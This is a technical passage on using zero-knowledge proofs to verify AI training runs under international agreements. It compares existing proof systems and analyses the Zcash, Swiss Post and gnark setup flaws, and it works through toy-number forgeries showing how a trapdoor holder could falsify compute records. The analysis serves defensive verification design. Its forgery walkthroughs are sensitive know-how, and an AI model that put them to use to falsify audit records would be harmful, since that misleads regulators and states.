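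Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this difference acceptable for proofs about running a finished model, but not for proofs of training, where the verifier wants to know what the chips did. Even for a finished model, the commitment in *zkLLMPoT* covers a fixed-point copy of the weights. If the ledger holds a hash of the original weights, the trainer also has to prove that the copy was made from those weights. Otherwise the trainer could submit one model for testing and deploy another.

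The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the GPU's own arithmetic. Its zkVM would split each number into sign, exponent and significant digits, and check the multiplication and rounding with whole numbers. They estimate about 90 constraints for one multiplication and addition, with a plausible range of 50 to 150. Activation functions need only about 15, because a table can list all 65,536 possible values of the 16-bit format. Different makes of GPU round and add differently, so programmers currently have to write a separate circuit for each.

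Another approach is to prove that a result is approximately right. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient proof of this kind for whole circuits in which both trainer and verifier compute with rounding errors. The verifier sets a tolerance Δ. It accepts every honest result within a smaller distance Δ₀ of the exact one, and almost always rejects a result that is off by more than Δ. It may accept or reject a result whose error is between Δ₀ and Δ.

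Every check has to allow for a small error, and a cheating trainer could use that allowance in each round to shrink a large error until it passes. Das and colleagues work backwards from the final check to choose allowances that keep a large error detectable. The precision their proof requires grows roughly in proportion to the depth of the circuit. A language model is thousands of operations deep, so the proof would need far more than the 24 bits that GPUs use for running sums.

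The work is theoretical so far, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider an earlier result of this type a promising alternative to checking single entries, and estimate that an algebraic shortcut would reduce their main proving workload by a factor of 10 to 100. A tolerance would also let small deliberate changes pass, which a check of exact hashes does not.

### What the existing systems prove

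*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) presented a zero-knowledge proof of training for logistic regression, a simple statistical model. *zkLLMPoT* reran this system on a model with about 1,000 parameters. Committing took about an hour, proving took ten minutes, and the proof was 350 megabytes.

zkDL proves every step of training, including the gradients, for a network with eight layers and 10 million weights. Because the trainer commits to the values on both sides of each activation function, the layers and steps become separate problems of the same shape, which the trainer can stack and prove together. Proving one step alone in the usual order took 49 seconds. Aggregating the layers within a step reduced this to 6.2 seconds, and combining 16 or more steps reduced it to about 0.85 seconds per step. The trainer has to keep the data for all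 the steps it combines. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) gives "tens of seconds" for a network of this size, which fits only the slowest of these versions.

The reported model sizes also need to be read with care. According to a 2023 notice from IACR, an association of cryptologists, the first version of the zkDL paper claimed a time of under a minute per step for a network with 200 million weights. The later version describes the network as having 10 million weights.

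Kaizen, introduced in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024), takes about 15 minutes to prove each training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network that also has 10 million weights. VGG-11 applies each weight at many positions in an image, so a step involves more work than one would expect from the number of weights. But each Kaizen proof also confirms the previous one, so the verifier only has to check the last, which takes 130 milliseconds however long the run was. Checking a zkDL proof takes about 0.19 seconds per step even with 1,024 steps combined, or more than five hours for 100,000 steps.

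The published proofs of training for language models cover only fine-tuning. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), later renamed VeriLoRA, generates proofs of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small additional matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For a 5,120 by 5,120 weight matrix, rank-8 LoRA trains two matrices with 81,920 weights in total, or 0.3 percent of the original number. The proof covers the forward pass, the gradients and the update for models with up to 13 billion weights.

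In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer proves a finished model's score on test texts rather than the steps of its training. The trainer commits to the model before the auditor picks the texts. The proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for 13 billion. These times are sums of separate benchmarks on artificial data, with some values interpolated, rather than measurements of complete proofs. The trainer also commits to the weights once per model, which takes about another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights.

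The table also includes zkLLM, which proves that a committed language model produced a given output. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report the times shown for zkLLM and VeriLoRA, and the last row is their own unbuilt design.

| System | What it proves | Largest model | Proving time | Commitment scheme | Secret setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkDL | Every training step | 10 million weights | 0.85 seconds per step, with 1,024 steps combined | Pedersen (Hyrax) | No |
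| Kaizen | Every training step | 10 million | 15 minutes per step | Polynomial commitments that can be aggregated | Depends on the commitment used |
| zkLLM | One run of a finished model | 13 billion | Under 15 minutes | Pedersen type | No |
| VeriLoRA | One step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 250 seconds | Polynomial commitment, such as Hyrax | Not with Hyrax |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Pedersen (Hyrax) | No |
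| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Sampled parts of a training step | 405 billion (planned) | 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs (estimate) | Merkle roots | Only with a Groth16 wrapper |

A verifier may not be able to tell from a proof system's name whether it needs a trusted setup, as the entry for Kaizen shows. Sumcheck itself needs no secret, but the trainer can combine it with Hyrax, which needs none either, or with KZG, which needs a setup ceremony. *ZKTorch* (2025), which proves the outputs of a standard set of models for small devices, builds on a scheme that uses pairings. Such schemes often need a powers-of-tau string, so a verifier should ask where the parameters came from.

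None of these systems is close to proving a frontier training run. At 250 seconds per step, VeriLoRA would need 289 days on one GPU to prove 100,000 steps of fine-tuning, each on a single small batch. A proof of pre-training would also have to cover the gradient and update for every weight in a far larger model.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, skip the training steps and prove that the finished model is close to the best possible one for the committed data. This works for convex problems such as logistic regression, where a small gradient shows that the optimum is near. A small gradient gives no such guarantee for language models, so the method doesn't work for them.

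### Does sampling remove the overhead?

Baker, Kulp and colleagues estimate in *Verifying international agreements on AI* (2025) that zero-knowledge proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 5 × 10^5, according to Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues. A $100 million run would then cost $50 trillion. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues reply that this figure applies only to proofs of the whole computation, and that spot checks reduce the cost by roughly five orders of magnitude.

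Most of that reduction comes from checking only a small part of the work. One of the matrix multiplications in a layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces 33.6 million entries for a slice of 2,048 tokens, and checking only 4,605 of them reduces the work by a factor of about 7,300. Using special circuits for floating-point arithmetic, instead of emulating it with ordinary zkVM instructions, reduces the work by another factor of 11, for a total of about 80,000.

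Without sampling, the design would be slower than Baker and colleagues assume. An H100 at 40 percent of its peak speed performs about 2 × 10^14 multiply-add operations per second. At 90 constraints per operation and the paper's assumed speed of a million constraints per second, a GPU can prove about 11,000 operations per second. Checking every operation would take about 18 billion times as long as the training. Proving is this slow because it must reproduce the GPU's exact rounding, which rules out the shortcuts that fixed-point systems use.

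The two estimates are therefore consistent. The higher one is for near-certainty that every operation was correct, and the lower one is for a spot check, which would usually miss a single incorrect operation.

Baker and colleagues also object that a proof would reveal the model's architecture. The verifier must know the architecture in zkDL and *zkLLMPoT*. The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps the specification private and uses the same public checking program for every model, but the number of published roots still reveals the number of layers.

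### How a secret setup can return

The zkVM design relies on hash-based proofs, which need no ceremony. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues chose the zkVM from the company RISC Zero as their reference implementation, although their design would work with others. RISC Zero's software can also wrap the hash-based proof in a Groth16 proof for use on blockchains, where every byte and calculation costs money. This wrapper uses the curve BN254, on which the final proof takes only 128 bytes.

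Groth16 needs a trusted setup, so RISC Zero held a ceremony with 238 contributions for its Groth16 wrapper. A state that did not take part would have to trust that at least one contributor to that ceremony was honest, and also at least one contributor to the universal phase before it.

A verifier might easily overlook this, because the zkVM is correctly described as hash-based and the wrapper is only an output option. An engineer might turn on the wrapper later to save space, without anyone reopening the agreement. The agreement should therefore specify the format of the final proof as well as the proof system.

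The ceremony covers the circuit that checks the zkVM's proofs, so it remains valid when the parties change the rules for training. Changing that circuit, however, requires a new second phase.

The wrapper would save very little space on a treaty ledger. Even 1,000 hash-based proofs of 200 kilobytes each take up far less space than the Merkle roots. States have little reason to accept a trapdoor for such a small saving.

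### What proofs without a secret assume

Other transparent proofs are longer. A Kaizen proof is 1.63 megabytes, and *zkLLMPoT* proofs are 17 to 20 megabytes for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights. Both are still small compared with the data of a training run, so size is not a strong argument against transparent systems, and the assumptions behind these systems deserve more attention.

Proofs that use Pedersen commitments assume that nobody can compute discrete logarithms in the group. In *zkLLMPoT*, the total risk is about 2^−127. Nearly all of it comes from this assumption and the security of the openings, while the random checks contribute less than 2^−209.

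**Hash functions.** The trainer's Merkle trees use Poseidon, a hash function from 2019. Its simple algebraic structure means that proving a hash takes little compute, but it also gives attackers more structure to exploit. Cryptanalysts have broken versions with fewer rounds, though not the full function. If someone found collisions in the full version, a trainer could open one root to two different tensors. The network tap's SHA-256 tree would still fix the traffic between servers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues note that another hash with a low constraint count could replace Poseidon.

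**The Fiat-Shamir transform.** In the sumcheck example, the verifier picked t = 5 after seeing the polynomial. The false polynomial 3 + 6t + t² agrees with the true one only at t = 0, so a trainer that could force t = 0 would pass the check with a false claim. A proof that anyone can check later has no live verifier to pick t, so the trainer computes t as a hash of the claim and the polynomial. With a good hash function, the trainer cannot control the result.

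Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, showed that this can fail for a widely used proof system based on sumcheck. For any hash function, they can construct a circuit that has an accepted proof of a false output. The circuit computes the hash function, so it can predict which random point will be checked and make the false output agree with the true one there. They can also rewrite any circuit so that it still computes the same function but has an accepted proof of a false output.

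The attack does not find collisions in the hash function, and it does not work when a live verifier picks the random numbers. It also cannot forge proofs for an ordinary circuit that the attacker had no part in designing. When a trainer supplies the circuit for an AI training proof, someone else should therefore check it. In *zkLLMPoT*, the trainer translates the agreed architecture into a circuit, so the auditor should repeat the translation and compare the results.

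The attack does not directly apply to the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, because its zkVM uses a different kind of proof. But in that design the trainer writes the specification, and the verifier cannot read it. The public checking program should therefore accept only a fixed list of ordinary training operations, so that the specification cannot contain a hidden hash function.

A verifier could avoid the transform by picking the random numbers itself. But the proof would then convince only that verifier, because others could not rule out that the verifier had told the trainer the numbers in advance.

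In a hash-based proof, the trainer encodes the values from the computation as a polynomial, evaluates it at, say, four times as many points as necessary, and commits to the results in a Merkle tree. Two different low-degree polynomials disagree at most points, so even one false value changes most of the results in the tree. The verifier then opens a few random points.

The number of queries a verifier needs depends on how close a false table can come to a valid one. With four times as many points, the proven bounds limit a cheater's chance of surviving each query to about 1/2. Many designers relied on a stronger conjecture, under which the chance is about 1/4. To reduce the total chance to about 2^−100, a verifier needs 100 queries under the proven bound but only 50 under the conjecture.

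In late 2025, several groups of cryptographers showed that the conjecture is false in its strongest form. Systems relying on the conjecture therefore had a smaller safety margin than their designers had claimed. The results left the proven bounds intact and did not give anyone a practical way to forge proofs. An agreement could require the proven bound, which would at most double the size of a proof, from about 200 to 400 kilobytes.

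**Correct software.** A proof shows only that the hidden numbers satisfy the circuit's equations. If a programmer leaves out an equation, a trainer can prove something false without breaking any cryptography. For example, zkDL writes a number as binary digits and uses the last digit for the sign. With three digits, the number is d₀ + 2d₁ − 4d₂, and the activation function multiplies it by 1 − d₂. The number 3 has the digits 1, 1 and 0, so the function returns 3. zkDL includes an equation that allows only the digits 0 and 1. Without it, a trainer could also write 3 with the digits −1, 0 and −1, and the function would return 6.

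In 2025 RISC Zero disclosed that versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2 of its zkVM lacked a constraint, which let a dishonest prover make some instructions, including division, use the value of one input in place of the other. The underlying proof system was sound and nobody held a trapdoor, but anyone who knew of the error could have proved false results until the company fixed it in a later version.

The floating-point circuits that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose would be new and intricate, with separate rules for rounding, very small numbers and each type of GPU, so early versions would probably contain errors. States could require every proof to be produced by two independently written zkVMs, so that a forger would need to find an error in both. The paper estimates that an audit would cost $326,000. Requiring two proofs would raise that to about $650,000, which is less than 1 percent of a $100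 million training budget.

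## Setups that failed in practice

Flaws in the cryptocurrency Zcash (found in 2018), a Swiss voting system (2019) and the software library gnark (2024) show how parameters and commitments can let false proofs pass. An attacker could have exploited any of these flaws without stealing a secret from a ceremony.

### Zcash's first parameters

Zcash lets people make payments without revealing the sender, receiver or amount. Each hidden payment carries a zero-knowledge proof that the coins exist and have not already been spent. The first version, Sprout, used BCTV14, a proof system published in 2014 as a faster variant of Pinocchio. Anyone who knew the secret behind its parameters could have created coins from nothing, so six participants held a ceremony in 2016 that was meant to ensure nobody knew it. There is no sign that they failed.

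*On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant* (Gabizon, 2019) traces the flaw to redundant elements that the ceremony had to compute and that are absent from the original Pinocchio. With these elements, anyone could turn a valid proof for one public statement into a proof for any other.

To check a proof, the verifier computes a public part from the statement and adds it to a hidden part supplied by the prover. The prover must also supply a copy of the hidden part multiplied by a secret factor that nobody knows. An honest prover can assemble this copy because the parameters include multiplied copies of the elements that belong in the hidden part. A prover should be unable to include a public element in the hidden part, because it should have no multiplied copy of that element, but the BCTV14 procedure produced those copies as well.

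Suppose the public element is 4 and the secret factor is 3, written as plain numbers instead of hidden exponents. For a true statement with the public value 2 and the hidden part 5, the verifier's total is 2 × 4 + 5 = 13, and the prover's copy is 3 × 5 = 15. A forger wants the same proof to pass for the public value 1. The verifier now adds only 4, so the hidden part must increase to 9 to keep the total at 13, and the copy must increase to 3 × 9 = 27. The difference of 12 between the two copies is the redundant element, 3 × 4, which the forger can add without learning the factor 3. On a compute ledger, the public value could be a Merkle root, and a trainer could turn an honest proof about one log into a proof about another log whose compute exceeds the limit.

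The redundant elements were in the ceremony's transcript, which the company behind Zcash put online shortly after the launch in 2016. The parameter file that Zcash users downloaded did not contain them, because its format had no place for them.

Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, noticed the flaw on 1 March 2018, the night before he was to speak on the ceremony's protocol. Many experts had missed it. Parno (2015), in *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, had found a different mistake in the same line of work. According to Electric Coin Company (2019), BCTV14 had no security proof and relied mainly on its similarity to Pinocchio. The company's team had tried to write a proof in 2017 but didn't notice the flaw. Fuchsbauer had built one of his systems on BCTV14 and later had to correct that system too.

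For eight months only four people knew about the flaw. They feared that any public hint would lead an attacker to the transcript before they could replace the parameters, so they took the transcript offline and claimed that someone had deleted it by accident. Gabizon suggested an emergency upgrade with new parameters. They instead chose his colleague Sean Bowe's plan to hide the repair in Sapling, an upgrade already planned, by moving the old addresses to Groth16 and new parameters. Sapling took effect on 28 October 2018. In November the company warned Horizen and Komodo, two other projects that held most of the remaining money at risk, but did not tell them what the flaw was. It informed the public on 5 February 2019.

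The secrecy probably protected Zcash's users, but it would be hard to justify under a treaty. States would need the transcript to check that a ceremony included their contribution, and Zcash's was unavailable for more than eight months on a pretext. The company put it back online on 18 November, eleven weeks before the public announcement. After that, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it against any project still using the old parameters.

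It is impossible to tell from the proofs whether anyone used the flaw, because a forged payment looks like a genuine one. Electric Coin Company believes nobody did, because finding the flaw took rare expertise, few people seemed to have downloaded the transcript, and a search of the blockchain did not find a trace that some attacks might have left.

The company also watched the total number of coins in hidden Sprout addresses, which outsiders can calculate from deposits and withdrawals. This test can miss forged coins. If honest users deposit 1,000 coins and a forger creates and withdraws 300, the total falls to 700, which looks normal. The theft becomes visible only when the honest users try to withdraw more than 700. The nearest equivalent for a compute ledger, comparison with installed chip-hours, is even rougher.

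### The Swiss Post voting system

The closest precedent for an official body that runs a ledger of Pedersen commitments is the online voting system, made by the company Scytl, that Swiss Post wanted to offer the cantons. Before counting, a series of servers shuffled and re-encrypted the votes so that nobody could link a vote to a voter. Each server had to prove that it had changed only the order and the encryption. These proofs were supposed to make the result trustworthy as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

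The shuffle proof uses Pedersen commitments with several generators. Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019), in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, found that each server produced its own generators by drawing a random exponent and raising a known group element to that power. The exponent is the trapdoor. A dishonest operator could keep it instead of deleting it, and the verifiers could not tell, because the generators look equally random either way.

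Lewis and colleagues published example proofs in which a server turns the votes 2, 2, 3, 7 into 2, 3, 3, 7. The system represents each candidate by a small prime number, so candidate 2 loses a vote to candidate 3 and with it the election. In the proof, the server commits to the order of the votes and then receives a random challenge, say 2. It commits to the powers of the challenge (2, 4, 8 and 16) in the order of its shuffle, and has to pass two tests:

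- The committed numbers are the powers of the challenge, in the order to which the server committed first.
- Raising each output vote to its committed number and multiplying the results gives the same product as raising the input votes to 2, 4, 8 and 16.

The input product is 2^2 × 2^4 × 3^8 × 7^16. The altered votes give 2^2 × 3^4 × 3^8 × 7^16, which is not equal to the input product, so a server that cheats without knowing the trapdoor fails the second test. A server that knows the trapdoor treats the commitment as 2, 4, 8 and 16 in the first test and as 6, 0, 8 and 16 in the second. The altered votes then give 2^6 × 3^0 × 3^8 × 7^16, which equals the input product, and both tests pass.

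The real test ran on encrypted votes, so the server also needed the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt the votes it manipulated. It could get them from hacked devices, or guess them if the devices' random number generators were weak. The last server in the series didn't need these numbers, but it could change votes into valid votes for another candidate only if the election parameters were related in a special way. Otherwise it could only make selected ballots invalid.

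Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found the same fault independently. They could all examine the source code because Swiss rules required Swiss Post to publish it. More than 3,000 people had joined an official hacking test, but Lewis and colleagues worked from a copy circulating online. The official terms would have restricted when they could publish.

Lewis and colleagues point out that no change to the audit procedure could have made abuse detectable, because the forged proof passes every test. The only remedy is to check where the generators came from. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019), the system therefore did not meet the legal requirements. It had never been used in a real vote, so no past result was in doubt.

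Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019) stressed that an attacker would have needed control of the company's secured computers and help from several insiders. This is a weak defence, since the proofs were meant to protect voters against insiders. Swiss Post also said that the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account.

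Swiss Post and Scytl said they had switched to a US government standard that computes each generator by hashing a public seed. Lewis and colleagues considered this appropriate, although they had not seen the new code. They added that every verifier must recompute the generators, and that the primes p and q should also come from a verifiable procedure.

Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, later described how the error had gone undetected. Scytl's software already contained a correct procedure for producing generators, but nothing called it, and as far as they know, no official audit caught this. The specification described the insecure method, and Scytl's formal security proof assumed that the shuffle was sound. A regulator that audits a compute ledger should therefore test the generators in use rather than rely on the documentation.

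Haines and colleagues also examined other voting software and found that the UniCrypt library generated generators safely for numbers modulo a prime but unsafely for elliptic curves, where a student had written the code. Changing about three lines would have switched most of the systems built on UniCrypt to the unsafe version. Two implementations from the Stadium project had the same fault, while Verificatum and a prototype called CHVote produced their generators correctly. Haines and colleagues recommend using only public generation where it is possible, as it is for Pedersen commitments. A ceremony would take more effort and add ways for the setup to fail.

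The same researchers found a separate error in how Scytl's system applied the Fiat-Shamir transform. The hash that produced the challenge left out part of the statement, so a cheater without a trapdoor could compute the proof first and then pick a false statement to fit it. One of the errors also affected the older system that four cantons had been using, and Swiss Post (2019) withheld its system from the vote of 19 May. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* reports no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes.

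### gnark's extension to Groth16

gnark is a widely used open-source library for writing circuits and producing proofs. Its version of Groth16 adds commitments to solve a practical problem. Circuits often check many equations at once by combining them with a random challenge, and the challenge must depend on the hidden values, or a cheater could choose the values to suit it. Computing a hash inside the circuit would be expensive. gnark instead splits some of the hidden values off from the proof as a Pedersen-type commitment. The verifier hashes the commitment outside the circuit and feeds the result back in as the challenge. The commitment should fix the values and reveal nothing about them. Zellic, a security company, found that it did neither.

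A circuit can have several commitments, each for its own set of hidden values. To show that a commitment contains only values from its set, the prover also sends the commitment raised to a secret power σ. The setup publishes the generators both plain and raised to σ, so a prover can do this only for combinations of those generators. Up to version 0.10.0, gnark used the same σ for all commitments in a proof, which saved the verifier some work. This broke soundness because a commitment could pass the check with generators from another set, so a cheating prover could move values between commitments.

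Suppose a compute log has entries 5 and 4, and a circuit compares it with a summary by checking that 5 + 4c equals the same combination of the summary's entries. The challenge c is the hash of the first of two commitments. If the trainer moves everything from the first commitment into the second, the first is empty and its hash, say 3, is known in advance. The trainer can then put 2 and 5 into the summary, since 5 + 4 × 3 and 2 + 5 × 3 are both 17. The proof passes even though the total has fallen from 9 to 7. With an honest commitment, every change to the summary would change c unpredictably.

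Zellic demonstrated the attack with a small change to gnark's proving program and no change to the verifier. The attack works with any fixed value, not just an empty commitment, which might look suspicious, so a verifier could not rely on spotting forgeries. Circuits with only one commitment were safe, including those that used commitments only for gnark's standard range checks.

gnark's commitments left out h^r, the random factor that makes a Pedersen commitment hiding. Zellic demonstrated the bug by recovering hidden values from a range check, so it also affected circuits that the first bug had not. Fuchsbauer's proof that Groth16 protects the trainer's data covers the original system, so it did not apply to gnark's modified version.

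An attacker needs only the published proof to test guesses at the hidden values, and the testing leaves no trace. gnark fixed both bugs in version 0.11.0. It now uses a different σ for each commitment, which requires one pairing per commitment plus one more, instead of two in total. Since σ comes from the setup, an application with several commitments also needs new parameters. The update cannot protect values in proofs that are already public.

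### What a ceremony can prevent

A multi-party ceremony is a defence against one thing, a person who learns the trapdoor while generating the parameters. Most of what went wrong in these cases was something else:

| Failure | Example | Would a ceremony have prevented it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked secret | None of the three cases | Yes, if one participant deleted its factor | A transparent setup, where the proof system allows one |
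| Flawed protocol | Zcash Sprout | No, the ceremony produced the harmful elements | A security proof for the exact protocol |
| Unexplained parameters | Swiss Post | Yes, but hashing a public seed is simpler | Recomputing every generator |
| Faulty proof software | gnark | No | Independent review and a second implementation |

gnark's shared σ could also count as a flawed protocol, since it was a shortcut in the design. The label matters less than the fact that a cheater never had to know σ. A thousand honest participants could have generated it together and deleted their factors, and the forged proofs would still have passed.

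The Swiss generators were a problem because the prover had produced them without explaining how, not because a secret had leaked. Nothing suggests that anyone kept the exponents. Lewis and colleagues also found no evidence of intent, but noted that a deliberate backdoor would best be disguised as a plausible mistake. A verifier should therefore reject parameters of unknown origin even without evidence of bad faith.

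A ceremony also fails if the developers skip part of it. Groth16's second phase starts from δ = 1, so everyone knows δ if an application goes live with the starting parameters. In the earlier example with α = 3, β = 4 and S = 6, a forger uses the public elements for α and β and computes D = −6, which is 5 modulo 11. The two sides of the verifier's equation are 3 × 4 = 12 and 12 + 6 + 5 = 23, both equal to 1 modulo 11, so the forged proof passes.

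Ordinary testing would miss this, because honest proofs work normally with such parameters. But a verifier can easily check whether the published element g^δ equals g, which would mean δ is 1, and reject the parameters if it does. The verifier should also reject parameters whose second phase had only one contribution, from the developer, because one person may know δ even though g^δ looks random.

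## What a compromised setup does to existing records

A verifier may check the parameters on the first day and still learn years later that somebody knows the trapdoor. By then the ledger holds thousands of commitments and proofs made with those parameters. How many still count as evidence depends on which scheme the trainer used and when the trainer opened the commitments.

### Why more samples do not help

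Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' error bound for sampled checks includes a binding term, T · ε(bind), which is negligible because the trainer commits with hash functions. If the trainer instead used Pedersen commitments for its tensors and knew the trapdoor, ε(bind) would be 1. The binding term alone would then be at least 1, so the bound would no longer limit the error.

A trainer with the trapdoor can decide what its record says after it learns which steps the verifier has sampled. It can train on forbidden data, commit to the results, and wait until the verifier names a step before computing what the declared step would have produced. In the toy group (p = 23, q = 11, g = 2, h = 13, trapdoor 7), suppose the real result was 5 and the declared step gives 9. The trainer can open its commitment, 16, as 9 by giving r = 4.

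Checking every step would not stop this, because the proofs are zero-knowledge and the verifier never sees the weights. The trainer can open the same commitment to one set of weights as the result of step 500 and to a different set as the starting point of step 501. Only the network tap, which hashes with SHA-256, would still limit what the trainer can claim.

### Entries before and after the leak

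Suppose a ledger's parameters date from January 2027 and a trainer learns the trapdoor in June 2031.

An opening that the trainer published in 2029 is still good evidence, because the trainer could not have computed a second opening then. If it presents one in 2032, the verifier can reject it. A Groth16 proof that has been on the ledger since 2029 is also still good evidence. The dates have to be reliable, so if the trainer opens an entry privately to one regulator, both sides should sign the opening and put a salted hash of it on the ledger the same day.

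A commitment from 2029 that the trainer first opens in 2032 proves very little. The ledger shows that the trainer published the number 16 in 2029, but with the trapdoor the trainer can open 16 to any of the eleven possible contents. Commitments made after June 2031 have the same weakness.

Some entries have been opened only as part of a total. In the earlier example, the trainer committed to 5 units for January and 4 for February, then opened only their sum, 9 units with r = 9. If it did so before the leak, that total stays fixed, but the trapdoor now lets the trainer open January as 2 with r = 5 and February as 7 with r = 4. These openings still add up to 9 units and r = 9, but they move 3 units from January to February, which could hide a large run in January.

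### When nobody knows the date of the leak

A verifier usually discovers a leak because someone publishes the trapdoor or because two openings of the same entry turn up. This shows only the latest date the leak could have happened. It could have happened as early as the day of the setup, because whoever generated the parameters may have kept the secret. Unless investigators can establish a later date, everything that relies on the parameters becomes doubtful, including the opening from 2029. A state that deleted its own factor in the ceremony can rule out that the participants conspired, but it cannot prove this to others.

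The openings don't help narrow down the date, because the r′ that a cheater computes looks as random as an honest r. A cheater can be detected only if it opens the same entry to two different values, which a careful cheater avoids. Finding no forgeries is therefore weak evidence that there were none, as it was for Zcash.

### Damage by scheme

| On the ledger | What someone with the trapdoor can do | What the verifier can still check |
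|---|---|---|
| Merkle root | Nothing new | Everything under the root |
| Pedersen commitment | Open their own entries to other values and forge range proofs | Logs under Merkle roots, chip counts |
| KZG commitment | Forge openings of anyone's entries | Logs under Merkle roots, chip counts |
| Groth16 proof | Prove false statements about any root | The data under the root |
| Groth16 wrapper around a hash-based proof | Forge the wrapper | The inner proof, if the trainer kept it |

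The compute totals in Pedersen commitments are the most exposed, because the ledger may hold no other record of them. If the trainer also committed to its activity log with a Merkle root, the verifier can ask for the log and add up the hours again.

If the secret from a Groth16 setup leaks, the verifier can ask the trainer to prove the same statement again with a hash-based system, or to open part of the data committed under the root. Both options require the trainer to have kept the data. Repair is easiest when Groth16 was used only to wrap other proofs. Those inner proofs are small, so the trainer has no good reason to delete them, and they remain valid evidence even if the Groth16 setup is compromised.

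### Remedies and their price

Ruffing and Malavolta (2017), in *Switch Commitments*, describe the basic difficulty for cryptocurrencies. A better scheme protects future transactions but cannot repair the ones already on the blockchain. For a training ledger, this means that most remedies have to be in place before the leak. They also differ in how well they work against a trainer that held the trapdoor from the start:

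| Remedy | Price | If the trainer always had the trapdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Dated hash of each opening | 32 bytes per entry, no perfect hiding | Fixes single entries, but not hidden sums |
| ElGamal commitment | Hiding fails if anyone learns the trapdoor; longer range proofs | Works |
| Switch commitment | Slightly less than ElGamal until the switch | Fails |
| New parameters and new commitments | A new setup; the trainer needs its old data | Only prevents further changes |
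| Replay from checkpoints | Petabytes of storage and new computation | Works if Merkle roots cover the checkpoints |

To add a dated hash, the trainer publishes H(s ‖ m ‖ r) next to each Pedersen commitment, where s is a new salt. To open the entry later, the trainer must also open the hash, and a different pair m′ and r′ will not match it. The salt is needed even though r is random, because without it someone with a quantum computer could calculate the r that goes with each plausible total m and test each pair against the hash.

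The hashes do not protect totals that the trainer opens only as a sum. Suppose the trainer has published hashes for January's 5 units and February's 4. With the trapdoor, it can open the product of the two Pedersen commitments, 18, as a total of 7 with r = 3, even though the true total is 9. The verifier could detect the lie by having the trainer open both months, but the Pedersen commitments were meant to avoid that. Requiring a hash-based zero-knowledge proof that the hashed values add up to the total would also prevent the lie, but it would make the Pedersen commitments unnecessary.

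### Giving up perfect hiding

An ElGamal commitment adds a second group element that fixes the random number:

(g^r, g^m h^r)

For January's 5 units with r = 3, this gives (8, 16). Only r = 3 gives 8, and with r = 3 only a value of 5 gives 16. This is true even for someone who knows the trapdoor, so ElGamal commitments are perfectly binding. They can still be added without being opened, because multiplying two commitments element by element gives a commitment to the sum of their values.

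No commitment can be both perfectly binding and perfectly hiding, so ElGamal commitments, which are perfectly binding, cannot be perfectly hiding. Someone who knows τ = 7 can raise the first element to that power, which gives 8^7 = 12 modulo 23, and divide the second element, 16, by 12. The result is 9, which equals 2^5 modulo 23, so the content is 5. With realistic numbers, the last step takes a few billion operations for a content below 2^64, which an ordinary computer can do. The trainer's privacy in an ElGamal ledger therefore depends on nobody having kept the trapdoor. Deriving the generators from a public constant is again the obvious choice.

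The range proofs also have to remain sound if the trainer knows the trapdoor, or the trainer could again make the yearly total wrap around. Bulletproofs fail this requirement because their soundness depends on the same kind of generators. A range proof that commits to each of the 64 binary digits separately with ElGamal remains sound, but it takes about 12 kilobytes, compared with 672 bytes for a Bulletproof. The extra size matters on a blockchain with millions of payments, but thirteen proofs a year take only about 160 kilobytes, which is negligible next to the Merkle roots.

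Ruffing and Malavolta wanted to avoid the long proofs as long as possible. In their scheme, users publish ElGamal commitments but at first rely on short proofs that are sound only while the trapdoor is unknown. If doubts arise, everyone switches to full openings and proofs that remain sound. A user could publish a second element that does not match the first opening, but without the trapdoor it would almost certainly correspond to an enormous number, outside the small range that committed values must come from.

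A trainer that already has the trapdoor can choose the mismatch. Suppose it publishes the pair (9, 16) for January. Before the switch, the verifier checks only the 16, which the trainer opens as 5 with r = 3. After the switch, the verifier also checks the 9, and the trainer opens the pair as 2 with r = 5, since 2^5 is 9 modulo 23. The trainer can prepare only one alternative per entry, in advance, but that is enough to revise a total. A verifier that checks both elements from the first day avoids this problem.

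Publishing the second element weakens hiding from the start, even if nobody ever switches. In *Hashed switch commitments*, a 2017 message to developers of the Mimblewimble payment design, Antioch proposed publishing only a 32-byte hash of a similar element combined with an independent random number. This keeps the content hidden from someone who can compute logarithms until its owner reveals the element.

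For compute totals, full ElGamal commitments seem better than any of these compromises. A company's monthly compute use in 2027 will hardly be a valuable secret in 2045, but a dispute about compliance might still depend on it. Weights and training data are different, but they belong under Merkle roots anyway.

### New parameters and old checkpoints

After the trapdoor leaks, the parties can generate new parameters and ask each trainer to commit to its old data again. A proof that the old and new commitments contain the same number is then worthless, because a cheater can open the old commitment to whatever number it puts in the new one. A trainer that held the trapdoor from the start can carry over its false totals in the same way.

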